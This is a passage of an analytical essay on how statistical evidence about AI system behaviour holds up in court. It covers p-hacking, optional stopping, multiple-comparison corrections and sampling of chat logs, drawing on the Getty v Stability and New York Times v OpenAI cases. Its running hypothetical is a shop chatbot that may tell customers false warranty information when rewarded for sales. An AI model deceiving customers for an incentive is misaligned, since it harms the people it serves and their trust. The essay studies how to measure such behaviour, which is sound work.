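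If the reward has no effect under any wording, the expert would get a significant result in the buyer's favour 2.5% of the time with a wording fixed in advance. The expert's actual procedure raises that to about 4.9%. About half of all attempts fail the halfway check and lead to a fresh start. An experiment that would have ended in a significant result for the buyer nearly always passes, so the check removes almost nothing except failures. If r is the overall rate, then r ≈ 0.0247 + 0.5r, where 0.0247 is the chance that an attempt passes the check and ends in such a result. This gives r ≈ 0.049. The rate rises because the expert keeps the early transcripts only when they look promising. If the expert had always discarded them and tested the final wording on new conversations, the rate would have stayed at 2.5%.

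On cross-examination, this expert might insist that the analysis would have been the same whatever the transcripts contained. Gelman and Loken find such claims implausible when nobody wrote the plan down beforehand. Or the expert might say that of course the question would have changed, and that a report should describe what the investigator found. Gelman and Loken have more sympathy for this answer, but an expert who gives it can no longer use the p-value to claim that chance would produce the difference less than 5% of the time. The expert can still present the difference as an observation and defend it on other grounds.

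The problem matters most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. If the chatbot answered falsely in 90% of conversations with the reward and 5% without it, a few changes of wording would not explain the gap. They could much more easily explain the buyer's gap between 12% and 6%.

### Stopping at a good moment

Statisticians in medicine were studying optional stopping decades before the replication crisis. Each look at the accumulating data adds another chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated the effect for several kinds of data, including yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an answer is false. Five looks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten looks raise it to about 19%. Most doctors would have struggled with the mathematics, and McPherson later presented the result in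 a two-page note for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Repeated looks at accumulating data raise the rate less because each look includes all the earlier data. With batches of equal size, the correlation between the results at look i and a later look j is √(i/j), which is about 0.95 for the ninth and tenth looks. The false-positive rate therefore keeps rising with each look, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

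The table below applies this to an expert who checks after every 20 conversations, which cost two cents each. The rate for 100 looks comes from a simulation by Patra and Jha (2026) in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, and the other rates come from Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*.

| Looks | Conversations | Cost | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $0.40 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 100 | $2 | 14.2% |
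| 10 | 200 | $4 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 400 | $8 | 24.6% |
| 100 | 2,000 | $40 | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | $400 | 53.0% |

If the buyer's expert had done this over 400 conversations, the chance of a false positive could have been as high as about one in four. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because the earliest checks would usually involve too few false answers to reach significance.

A larger sample does not by itself prevent false positives. Freuli, Noventa and Lombardi (2026), in *New frontiers in the p-hacking practices*, calculated the false-positive rate for samples of 40, 80, 160 and 320 with up to ten analyses. At every sample size, the rate rose with the number of analyses. Simmons and colleagues found that testing more often during data collection also produced more false positives. A simulated researcher who started with 10 observations per group and tested after each additional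 observation per group, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time. Testing only after every 20 additional observations per group reduced this to 13%.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), which deals with companies' experiments on their websites, notes that stopping at the first p-value below a fixed threshold can produce a false-positive rate of 100% if the sample can grow without limit. Medical researchers run out of patients and money long before a false positive becomes certain, and independent boards usually monitor their trials. But someone testing a chatbot can leave a program running overnight with an instruction to stop when p falls below 0.05.

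The finished report would show little sign that the expert had stopped at a lucky moment. It might list 260 conversations and a p-value of 0.04, and 260 is not an obviously suspicious number. The opponent would need to know how often the expert checked the results and when the expert would have given up. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* is sceptical about inflated error rates, but it accepts that the family-wise error rate of such an exploratory procedure cannot be calculated if nobody specified the number of checks in advance.

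Searching and stopping can also combine to raise the risk of a false positive. If the buyer's expert used only one measure but checked each of the 24 sets of conversations five times, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 97.5%, the same as for 72 independent tests.

### The developer's search for a null result

The shop wants a test that finds nothing, and it can get one even if the reward really makes its chatbot lie. Suppose the true rate of false answers rises from 6% to 12%. An experiment with 200 conversations in each group misses that rise about 44% of the time. If the shop's expert runs the experiment three times, the chance that at least one run shows no significant difference is

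1 − (1 − 0.44)^3 ≈ 0.82.

This is the buyer's formula with 44% in place of 5%, so the shop needs far fewer attempts. If the reward had the same effect in all 72 of the buyer's specifications, about 32 tests would miss it. The buyer could expect only 3.6 false positives if there were no effect, and about half of those would be in the wrong direction.

The runs the shop withholds could reverse the conclusion. Together, the three experiments contain 600 conversations in each group, and a single test on all of them would detect the rise about 95% of the time. An opponent who obtained the other two runs might therefore prove the effect from the shop's own data.

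But the shop may not need to withhold anything. A single test with only 50 conversations in each group helps the shop about as much as the best of three larger tests, and the shop's expert can describe it in full and truthfully say there were no others. Optional stopping is also easier for the shop. Most experiments show no significant difference in their first few dozen conversations, whether or not a real difference exists, so the expert can stop there.

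A count of attempts would not expose this kind of weakness, so the court would also have to ask whether the experiment was large enough to find an effect that matters. Patra and Jha explain that to show an effect is negligible, an investigator has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then use a different kind of test to produce evidence that the real one is smaller.

### Why the reported effect is too large

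Selection distorts the size of an effect as well as its apparent existence. With 200 conversations in each group and rates like the buyer's, a difference must reach about 5.6 percentage points to be significant. Smaller differences, including accurate ones, are left out of the report.

If the reward truly raised the rate of false answers from 6% to 12%, the experiments that reached significance would show an average rise of about 8 points instead of 6. The exaggeration is worse for smaller effects. If the true rise were from 6% to 8%, about one experiment in eight would reach significance, and those would show an average rise of about 6 points, three times the real one. An expert who tested for a real effect of 2 points and discarded the experiments that missed significance would typically report a 6-point rise, the same as the buyer's result.

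Early stopping also exaggerates the effect, because small samples reach significance only when the difference is very large. After 20 conversations, ten in each group, the buyer's p-value could fall below 0.05 only if the gap was at least 40 points, for example four false answers with the reward and none without it. An expert who stopped there with a significant result would report a gap at least that large. The shop's selection instead understates the effect. If the true rise was 6 points, the experiments with 200 conversations per group that failed to detect it would show an average rise of about 3.5 points.

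Exaggeration also occurs in medicine, where the testing is more careful. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials by van Zwet and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the effects reported in typical significant results were exaggerated on average. The 95% confidence intervals around those effects contained the true effect in only about 90% of cases, rather than the intended 95%. Exaggeration also helps explain why effects shrank in the Open Science Collaboration's replications.

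The buyer's lawyer would tell the jury that a reward doubled the rate of false answers. That claim could be wrong even if the reward has a real effect. If the reward raised the rate from 6% to 8%, for example, the increase would be one third.

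## Which claims depend on the number of attempts

The buyer might want to prove that the shop's chatbot misled one customer, or that it regularly misleads customers. The 71 missing tests hardly affect the first claim but could ruin the second. A lawyer can easily slide from one to the other, because the same transcript of a false answer seems to support both. It helps to separate five claims that a party might make:

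| Claim | In the warranty case | If the party hid a search |
|---|---|---|
| The system made this false statement to this person | The chatbot told the buyer that the warranty covers water damage | The record still proves the claim |
| The system can be made to say it | Some prompt produces that answer | The claim is still true, but the court can't tell how hard the answer was to get |
| The system says it at a certain rate in ordinary use | It misinforms 6% of customers who ask | The reported rate may be far from the real one |
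| An incentive makes the system say it more often | A reward for sales raises the rate | The p-value no longer means what it seems to |
| The system does not deceive | It answers customers truthfully | The clean result may be the best of many |

### What one false answer proves

An authentic transcript proves that the chatbot made the statement, no matter how many times the buyer asked or how often it answered truthfully in other conversations. The shop can still argue that the transcript is fake or incomplete. It can also use the number of attempts to contest whether the buyer relied on the answer. A buyer who received nine correct answers before the false one would struggle to show that the false one was the reason for the purchase.

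A transcript of a system stating a falsehood proves that the system can produce it, no matter how many attempts the tester made. A party also has the best case for searching when it is trying to prove this kind of claim. Suppose a medical chatbot wrongly says that two drugs are safe to take together in one of every 100,000 conversations. If it holds 100 million conversations a month, about 1,000 people a month receive that answer. A random test of 300 conversations would have a 0.3% chance of finding the error, and a tester would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance. Someone who deliberately asks about dangerous combinations might find it in an afternoon. A court that insisted on representative tests would not hear about many of the worst errors.

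Such a search shows that a danger exists, and if the tester reports it, the company can no longer say that it didn't know. But the search doesn't show how many people received the false answer. A system "can be made to say" something by anything from a plain question to a prompt that practically dictates the answer, so a court needs the complete prompt. The court would learn more if the tester also reran that prompt and reported how often it worked.

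### The Getty watermarks

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the English High Court of Justice had to decide how far outputs found by searching can prove what ordinary users saw. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly because the generator sometimes put imitations of the Getty and iStock watermarks on its pictures. The case concerns trade marks rather than deception, but Getty's evidence had the same weakness as a transcript that an expert obtains by searching.

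Getty had to satisfy what the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, called a threshold question. For each version of the model, it had to show that at least one real user in the UK had probably received a picture with a watermark. One was enough because Stability had not pleaded that the numbers were too small to matter, so Getty did not need to prove a rate. Both sides served notices of experiments, which set out their experiments and the facts they meant to prove by them, and the court allowed them to rely on those experiments. (Whether a party must also disclose the preliminary experiments is a separate question in English law.)

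Getty's expert, Professor Farid, designed the experiments with Getty's solicitors, Fieldfisher. Emma Varty, a solicitor there, took captions at random from a list in Getty's American lawsuit and used them as prompts. Farid had ChatGPT reword the captions to make more prompts. Varty also made up prompts in the style of the captions, and wrote short ones containing "news photo" or "vector art", phrases she thought might bring out a watermark. In cross-examination, she accepted that she was interested only in getting watermarks, and that ugly or absurd pictures would not have deterred her from using a prompt that produced watermarks.

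Stability argued that the prompts were contrived and that Getty had no evidence that real users wrote anything like them. Its expert, Professor Brox, called the experiments an "adversarial attack" but did not mean this as a criticism. He considered them valid as "a proof of existence" but not as evidence of probability. Farid agreed that they could not establish a precise probability, and both experts thought Getty's prompts probably overstated how common the watermarks were.

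The dispute therefore depended on what people actually type. Getty had searched 470,000 prompts from users of its own image generator and found 690 that shared at least five words with a Getty caption, or about 15 in every 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 prompts from users of Stability's later models contained one such match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might have written. The judge found no evidence that users of Stable Diffusion copied Getty's captions, and she rejected the captions, the rewordings and the imitations as unrepresentative. But she accepted the two short phrases. One real user had asked for "vector art" and received iStock watermarks, and another had used "news photo" in a prompt for a picture of Donald Trump in jail.

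The table compares the number of watermarked images from Getty's experiments with what the judge found about real users in the UK.

| Version | Watermarked images from Getty's experiments | Getty watermark seen by a real UK user | iStock watermark seen by a real UK user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 | Proved | Proved |
| 1.3 | 16 | Proved | Proved |
| 1.4 | 22 | Proved | Proved |
| 2.0 | 16 | Proved | Not proved |
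| 2.1 | 22 | Proved | Not proved |
| XL 1.0 | 1 | Not proved | Not proved |
| 1.6 | 3 | Not proved | Not proved |

Farid accepted that watermarks became less frequent in later versions, but a reader could not tell this from the 22 images for version 1.4 and the 22 for version 2.1 without knowing how many attempts produced each set. For XL 1.0 and 1.6, the court knew that Getty had made 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks, and that all of them failed. Getty's four images from these versions came from separate experiments for another part of the case, with prompts that the judge considered unrepresentative.

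The judge counted the failures against Getty. She also relied on internal messages about Stability's efforts to remove watermarked pictures from the training data, and on the lack of complaints on Reddit about the later versions. If she had seen only the four images, she might have found it easier to infer that those versions behaved like the earlier ones.

Getty could have looked at what real users received, because Stability had kept more than 243 million images that people had made on its DreamStudio website. Getty asked for them but dropped the request after Stability's solicitors objected that the transfer would take 472 hours and storage would be very expensive. At trial, Getty suggested that it would have acted differently if Stability had openly disputed the threshold question. The judge rejected this because Getty always had the burden of proof and could have analysed a sample.

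If a court applied the same reasoning to deception, it would ask whether customers write prompts like the expert's. It would probably accept "It covers water damage, doesn't it?" but probably not a three-paragraph role-play in which the chatbot must close a sale or lose its job, unless the plaintiff could find customers who had written something similar.

### Sampling real conversations

American news publishers took the route Getty had declined. The New York Times and others are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and allege, among other things, that ChatGPT "regurgitates" their articles, meaning it reproduces the text. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion and later asked the court for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million and reserved the right to ask for more. They chose the conversations themselves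 from a list that showed only limited information, such as dates.

The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. In its objection to the court's orders, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample for text from the publishers' works and produce only the matches. It argued that at least 99.994% of the conversations were unrelated to those works. Its software removed names and contact details, but a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status would still be private. For conversations that didn't match, OpenAI offered to use classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type without showing anyone the contents.

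Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs, citing an earlier order for an entire five-million-record sample in Concord's case against Anthropic. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he agreed that conversations unrelated to the publishers' works could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. He also found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users enough. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so another judge could reasonably accept a proposal like OpenAI's.

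The unrelated conversations also matter statistically, because they make up most of the denominator. A party that receives only the matches must trust its opponent's search. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side controls the search tool, the other may be unable to check whether the search missed anything or to test a different theory.

According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert counted 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. By OpenAI's account, the expert for the Times and the Daily News group arrived at 0.00011%, and the other publishers' experts found lower rates. The parties came close to agreeing on a number because they had the same data. The court had not ruled on the summary judgment motions as of 2 November, according to Rijo's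 *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

The 95% confidence interval for a count of 24 runs from about 15 to 36, so if the sample is representative, the rate is very low even at the upper end. But at 24 in 20 million, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances. OpenAI can therefore accurately call regurgitation extremely rare while the publishers accurately say it has happened thousands of times.

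The experts also searched for regurgitation deliberately. OpenAI reports that the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with unreleased models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. OpenAI's own expert aimed over 9,400 adversarial prompts at 19 works and obtained an average of 2.3% of their text. These percentages measure how much text a determined person can extract, so they can't be compared with the 0.00012%, which measures how often extraction happens in ordinary conversations.

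A sample can also be skewed before anyone analyses it. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI had deleted over a million of the conversations they chose and replaced them with others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages, and that 19 billion redactions made the sample unusable when OpenAI first produced it.

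If the roughly 1.7 million missing conversations had contained regurgitation at ten times the rate of the others, the expert would have counted about 43 instances instead of 24. The rate would have almost doubled but still been tiny. Choosing the wrong period could matter more, because a rate measured after a company fixes a problem is weak evidence of what users saw before. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it began filtering out regurgitated text.

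Lies are harder to count than copied articles because a program can find copied text by matching strings of words, but someone has to judge whether an answer is false. If an automated grader wrongly flagged 1% of truthful conversations, it would flag about 200,000 in a sample of 20 million, and a few dozen real lies would be hard to find among them. The buyer would do better to ask for a random sample of warranty conversations that is small enough for people to read.

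Once a tester finds a phrase that produces a falsehood, logs can also show how often customers use it and what answers they receive. Getty had found two such phrases but had to rely on a handful of public posts to show that anyone used them.

### Why logs cannot settle the effect of an incentive

Even a perfect sample of conversations would not show that a reward makes the shop's chatbot lie. If every customer talked to a chatbot with the same sales instructions, the logs contain no conversations under different instructions to compare. If the shop added the reward in March and false answers became more common, the cause might be the reward, a new model version, or a spring sale that brought in customers with different questions. The logs could separate these explanations only if the shop had randomly chosen which conversations included the reward. Nobody can go back to a logged conversation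 and ask the chatbot a neutral question to check whether it had the right information at the time.

The buyer therefore needs an incentive-variation test for this claim. An artificial prompt is less of a problem here than it was for Getty, because both groups of conversations use the same prompt and differ only in the reward. The test can show that the reward affects the system's behavior with that prompt, although the effect on real customers may be larger or smaller. An expert can bring the test closer to real use by taking the questions and the system prompt from the shop's logs.

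A hidden search does far more harm, because a p-value that the expert picked from 72 tests is weak evidence of any difference.

### How much a clean test proves

The shop may want to prove that its chatbot does not deceive customers at all. No test can establish this, but a test without a single lie can put a limit on how common lies are. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from solving

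(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For 300 conversations, p is 0.00994, so if the shop finds no lies in them, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A chatbot that serves a million customers a year could still tell nearly 10,000 lies at that rate. For any large n, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Three hundred polite questions about water damage reveal little about how the system answers customers who argue or ask about refunds. The conversations must also be independent, so repeating one question 300 times at temperature zero does not count as 300 conversations.

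The limit that OpenAI's evidence puts on the regurgitation rate depends on whether the outputs were independent. Its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected articles, collected over 68,000 outputs and found no regurgitation. If all the outputs were independent, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.0044%. But whether a model can reproduce an article probably depends a great deal on the article, and applying the rule to the 710 articles instead gives a limit of about 0.42%. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo, so such prompts could make the model regurgitate as many as 45,000 of them, and the expert's result would still be unsurprising.

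In the Getty case, Stability drew 1,000 prompts at random from a public collection and generated 4,000 images with each of four versions of the model. None had a watermark, yet the High Court of Justice found that two of those versions, 1.4 and 2.1, had produced watermarks for real users. The two results are compatible because, by the rule of three, the test could only put each version's watermark rate below 0.075%, even if all 4,000 images were independent. By Getty's figures, DreamStudio users had made 170 million images by October 2022, and 0.075% of those would be more than 120,000. The experts also thought that the collection leaned towards artists' prompts and probably understated the problem.

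The rule assumes that the shop ran only one test. If the chatbot lies in 1% of conversations and the shop runs 14 tests of 300 conversations each, it has about an even chance of getting at least one test with no lies, which it could file. The tests it withholds would disprove the claim that the chatbot never lies. A plaintiff can also legitimately search for a counterexample to such a claim, however long it takes. If the shop advertised that its chatbot never gives false information, a single authentic counterexample would refute that claim.

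## Correcting for many tests and for early stopping

If the buyer's expert disclosed all 72 results, the court could account for how many the expert had to choose from. Several statistical methods do this, and they differ in what they guarantee and in how much the expert must disclose.

### Dividing the threshold

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With k tests and a significance level of a, a result counts only if

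p < a/k.

For 72 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, which is 72 × 0.05/72 = 0.05. This is true however the tests are related, so the correction always keeps that chance, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%.

The buyer's 24 false answers against 12 gave a p-value of 0.036, which is far from significant after correction. A result of 40 against 12 would survive, because its p-value is about 0.00003, or about 0.002 after multiplying by 72. With 12 false answers in the no-reward group, the expert would need at least 34 in the reward group for the result to remain significant.

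Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many real effects:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with a/k, as in Bonferroni.
3. If it passes, compare the next with a/(k − 1), the one after that with a/(k − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure. That result and all the larger p-values count as not significant.

If ten of the buyer's tests had passed, the eleventh would need a p-value below 0.05/62, or about 0.0008, so Holm helps only a little when the family is large and few effects are real. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), which advises drug companies on trials that measure several outcomes, notes that neither method depends on assumptions about the data or the correlation between tests. Both methods suit a court for that reason, and because a judge with the p-values and an honest count of the tests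 can check the result with a calculator.

### Limiting the share of false findings

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that preventing even one false positive is often stricter than necessary. Their method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The investigator sorts the k p-values, finds the largest rank i for which

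p(i) ≤ (i/k) × q,

and declares that result and all the smaller p-values significant. Here q is the share of false findings the investigator will tolerate, often 5%.

Their example was a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, which compared 15 outcomes. Nine had p-values below 0.05. These are the five smallest, with the threshold that each method sets:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
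|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep three findings. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps a fourth, which happens to be the reduction in deaths.

This method suits a claim about a pattern. Suppose a regulator tests a chatbot's answers about 100 products and the method flags 30. One or two of those are probably false alarms, but the regulator could still conclude that the chatbot misleads customers about many products. Benjamini and Hochberg accept that family-wise control matters when a single error would make the overall conclusion wrong, as when someone picks one winner from a set of significant results. A plaintiff who files one result from a long list is in that position, because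 the method's guarantee covers the list as a whole and the filed result could easily be one of the errors.

The buyer's 0.036 would fail here too, unless at least 52 of the 72 tests were significant. But the expert could cheat by adding 200 tests in which the chatbot is certain to lie because the prompt orders it to. That would raise the threshold for the lowest p-value among the original 72 to about 0.037, and 0.036 would pass. Under Bonferroni, the extra tests would lower the threshold instead. The original proof also assumes that the tests are independent. Later work extended it to some kinds of overlap, but an expert who applies three measures to the same transcripts should explain why the extension covers them.

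### Shuffling the labels

Bonferroni treats the buyer's three measures as if they were unrelated, so it is stricter than it needs to be. The permutation method, which Westfall and Young developed, learns the amount of overlap from the data. In the warranty case, the expert would:

1. Take each of the 24 sets of conversations and randomly reassign the labels "reward" and "no reward" among its 400 conversations, leaving each conversation's three scores together.
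2. Recalculate all 72 test statistics and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Find how often the largest statistic from the shuffled data was at least as large as the one in the expert's report.

That proportion is the corrected p-value. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* writes it as

Pr(max |T| ≥ |t|),

where t is the reported statistic, the maximum runs over all the tests, and the probability assumes that none of them has a real effect. The shuffled labels mean nothing, so each round shows how impressive the best of 72 results can look by luck alone. *PERMUTOOLS*, which describes software for such tests, notes that this correction misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni or Holm.

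Accounting for agreement among the three measures would not make the buyer's result significant. The corrected p-value for 0.036 would be about 0.59 if the measures always agreed and about 0.93 if they were independent, and the true figure lies between those. A stronger result might become significant, because the threshold for a single test would lie between 0.0007 and 0.0021.

*Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* explains that N shuffles can't give a corrected p-value below about 1/(N + 1), so the minimum for 1,000 shuffles is about 0.001. A more serious limit in litigation is that the method needs the scores from every conversation in all 72 tests. An expert who deleted the failures but remembers how many there were can still use Bonferroni, which needs only the number of tests.

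### Which tests belong to the family

To use any of these methods, an analyst has to decide which tests to count together as a family. In the warranty case, a lawyer could argue for a family of one, because the buyer put one claim to the court. The family could also be the 72 specifications the expert compared, or the 9,600 conversations the expert typed prompts into. Dividing 0.05 by each count gives thresholds of 0.05, 0.0007 and 0.000005. The result with 40 false answers against 12 would pass the first two and fail the third.

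The most defensible family contains every comparison that the party could have offered in support of the claim, including pilot runs in which the expert compared the two groups, for a total of 72. Counting every prompt is too strict, because a message such as "hello", typed to check that the chatbot is working, produces no result that could be a false positive. It is too lenient to count only the claims put to the court, since the expert chose this claim's evidence from 72 results before the court saw any of it.

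A case may involve several claims, each with its own search. Under the FDA's guidance, a drug company that can succeed by showing an effect on any one of several outcomes must correct for having several chances to be lucky. If it must show an effect on all of them, it needs no such correction, because luck on one is not enough. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff who pleads three alternative theories and needs only one to win should count the tests behind all three together. A plaintiff who has to prove three elements can treat the tests behind each element as a separate family.

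Each side can still manipulate the number of tests counted. The buyer's lawyers might divide the search among 12 experts, each of whom tries six specifications and corrects for six. Each report would be sound on its own terms, but if there was no effect, the chance that at least one expert found something significant would be about 46%. The shop would argue for correcting the buyer's result for as many tests as possible. It could do the same with its own test, where a strict correction looks scrupulous but makes a real effect harder to find, so correcting should not count in favor of a party that claims to have found nothing. With 200 conversations in each group, the chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12% is about 55% without correction and about 10% after correcting for 72 tests.

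Software can take part of the decision away from the expert. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg corrections to every comparison it runs, including any the user later decides not to report. But it can't account for comparisons run outside it. Exploratory work often has no clear set of tests to count, and *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* cites Bender and Lange for the view that researchers should therefore correct only when their hypotheses are well targeted. The garden of forking paths makes this problem worse, because an expert who ran only one analysis has only one test to count on paper, so the correction leaves the 0.05 threshold unchanged.

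### One main hypothesis, chosen first

Drug companies avoid much of this by ranking their hypotheses before they see any results. The FDA's guidance separates outcomes into primary ones, which decide whether the trial succeeded; secondary ones, which may show further benefits; and exploratory ones. A single primary outcome needs no correction. Exploratory outcomes need none either, because companies generally do not use them to support conclusions.

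Before running any tests, the buyer's expert could have written down that the main test would use a commission on each warranty, the chatbot version the buyer used, and outright false statements as a share of all conversations. If that test had given p = 0.036, the result would have been significant at the 5% level, and the other 71 tests would not have weakened it.

An expert with several ranked hypotheses can use the fixed-sequence method, which tests them in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. This controls the family-wise error rate without lowering any threshold, but the outcome depends heavily on the order. In the FDA's example, the first test gives p = 0.59 and the second p = 0.001. The second result does not count, although it would have passed a Bonferroni correction. A party in that position will be tempted to claim that the second test was the main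 one, so the court needs a dated plan that the expert can't have edited after seeing the results.

The expert can also require an effect on every version of the chatbot. This stricter standard needs no correction for multiple tests, but it reduces statistical power. Two independent tests that each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will both detect it only 64% of the time.

### Many conversations, one prompt

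The buyer's expert asked the same question about water damage in all 9,600 conversations. At a normal sampling temperature, 200 answers are 200 pieces of evidence of how the chatbot answers that question. They are much weaker evidence of how it answers customers in general, who word their questions differently and ask about other things.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

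1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per prompt and ρ describes how much more alike two answers to the same prompt are than answers to different prompts. *GYROval* (2026) applies this to tests of language models and calls the practice of counting repeated answers as independent "pseudoreplication". If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for 200 answers to one prompt is 20.9. For estimating the overall rate of false answers, those conversations are worth about 200/20.9 ≈ 9.6 conversations that each used a different prompt. Even a million answers to the same prompt would be worth no more than ten.

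Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. An analyst who ignored the grouping would have claimed the precision of a test about nine times the size. Repeating questions reduces noise only up to a point. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

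An incentive-variation test has an advantage here because the expert can use the same prompts in both groups, so a question that often confuses the chatbot will raise the rate of false answers in both. The reward may still matter for some prompts and not for others. Suppose the expert had used 20 prompts, with ten conversations per prompt in each group, and again got 24 false answers against 12. If two prompts accounted for the whole difference, with six extra false answers each, the average effect across prompts would still be 6 points. But its standard error would be about 4.1 points instead of 2.9, and the p-value would rise from 0.036 to about 0.16.

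Prompt-level resampling shows the same weakness without a formula. The expert draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping all of each prompt's conversations, then recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. In this example, about 12% of the draws would miss both influential prompts and show no difference. Shuffling labels requires similar care. *Multi-level block permutation* gives an example from brain research in which some of the people studied were related. Some regions seemed significant when everyone was shuffled freely, but not when the shuffling respected family structure. An expert with several prompts should therefore shuffle the reward labels within each prompt.

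A multilevel model handles the dependence by estimating an effect for every prompt together with the spread between them. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, use a model of this form for a childcare programme at eight sites:

δ(j) ~ N(μ, σ²).

In the warranty case, δ(j) would be the reward's effect on prompt j, μ its average effect across prompts like these, and σ how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. The buyer's claim about customers in general concerns μ. Nobody can estimate σ from one prompt, so the model can't be used to judge how well the result would generalize to a different question.

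Twenty prompts may still be too few for some standard methods. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for one common adjustment, and reports that tests with 11 to 20 groups can have false-positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that ordinary confidence intervals fail on small tests with grouped questions. Strong effects tend to survive a proper adjustment. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how the framing of political questions changes a model's answers. The large framing effects remained after the adjustment, but several small effects linked to race and age did not.

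Writing more prompts helps only if they really differ. Twenty rewordings of "does it cover water damage?" may behave almost like one prompt.

### Planned looks at the data

An expert who wants to stop early can do so honestly by setting a stricter threshold for each look. Medical statisticians call these thresholds group-sequential boundaries. The two classic versions date from the 1970s: Pocock's uses the same threshold every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five equally spaced looks, both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%:

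| Look | Conversations so far | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 240 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.0158 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 |

The buyer's p-value of 0.036 after 400 conversations would be significant under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary but not under Pocock's, so the expert has to choose the boundary in advance. These boundaries correct only for repeated looks at one test, so an expert who also tried 72 specifications would first have to divide the 5% significance level among them.

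### E-values

Group-sequential boundaries require investigators to plan when they will look at the data. E-values, a more recent method, let them stop at any time for any reason. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the basic rule, which is to reject the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/a, or 20 at the 5% level.

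A bet makes the idea easier to follow. The buyer's expert starts with $1 and runs the conversations in pairs, one with the reward and one without. If both answers are true or both are false, the money stays the same. If exactly one is false and the reward has no effect, it is equally likely to come from either side. The expert bets that it will come from the reward side, at stakes that multiply the money by 4/3 after a win and by 2/3 after a loss. On average this gains nothing, because

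½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1.

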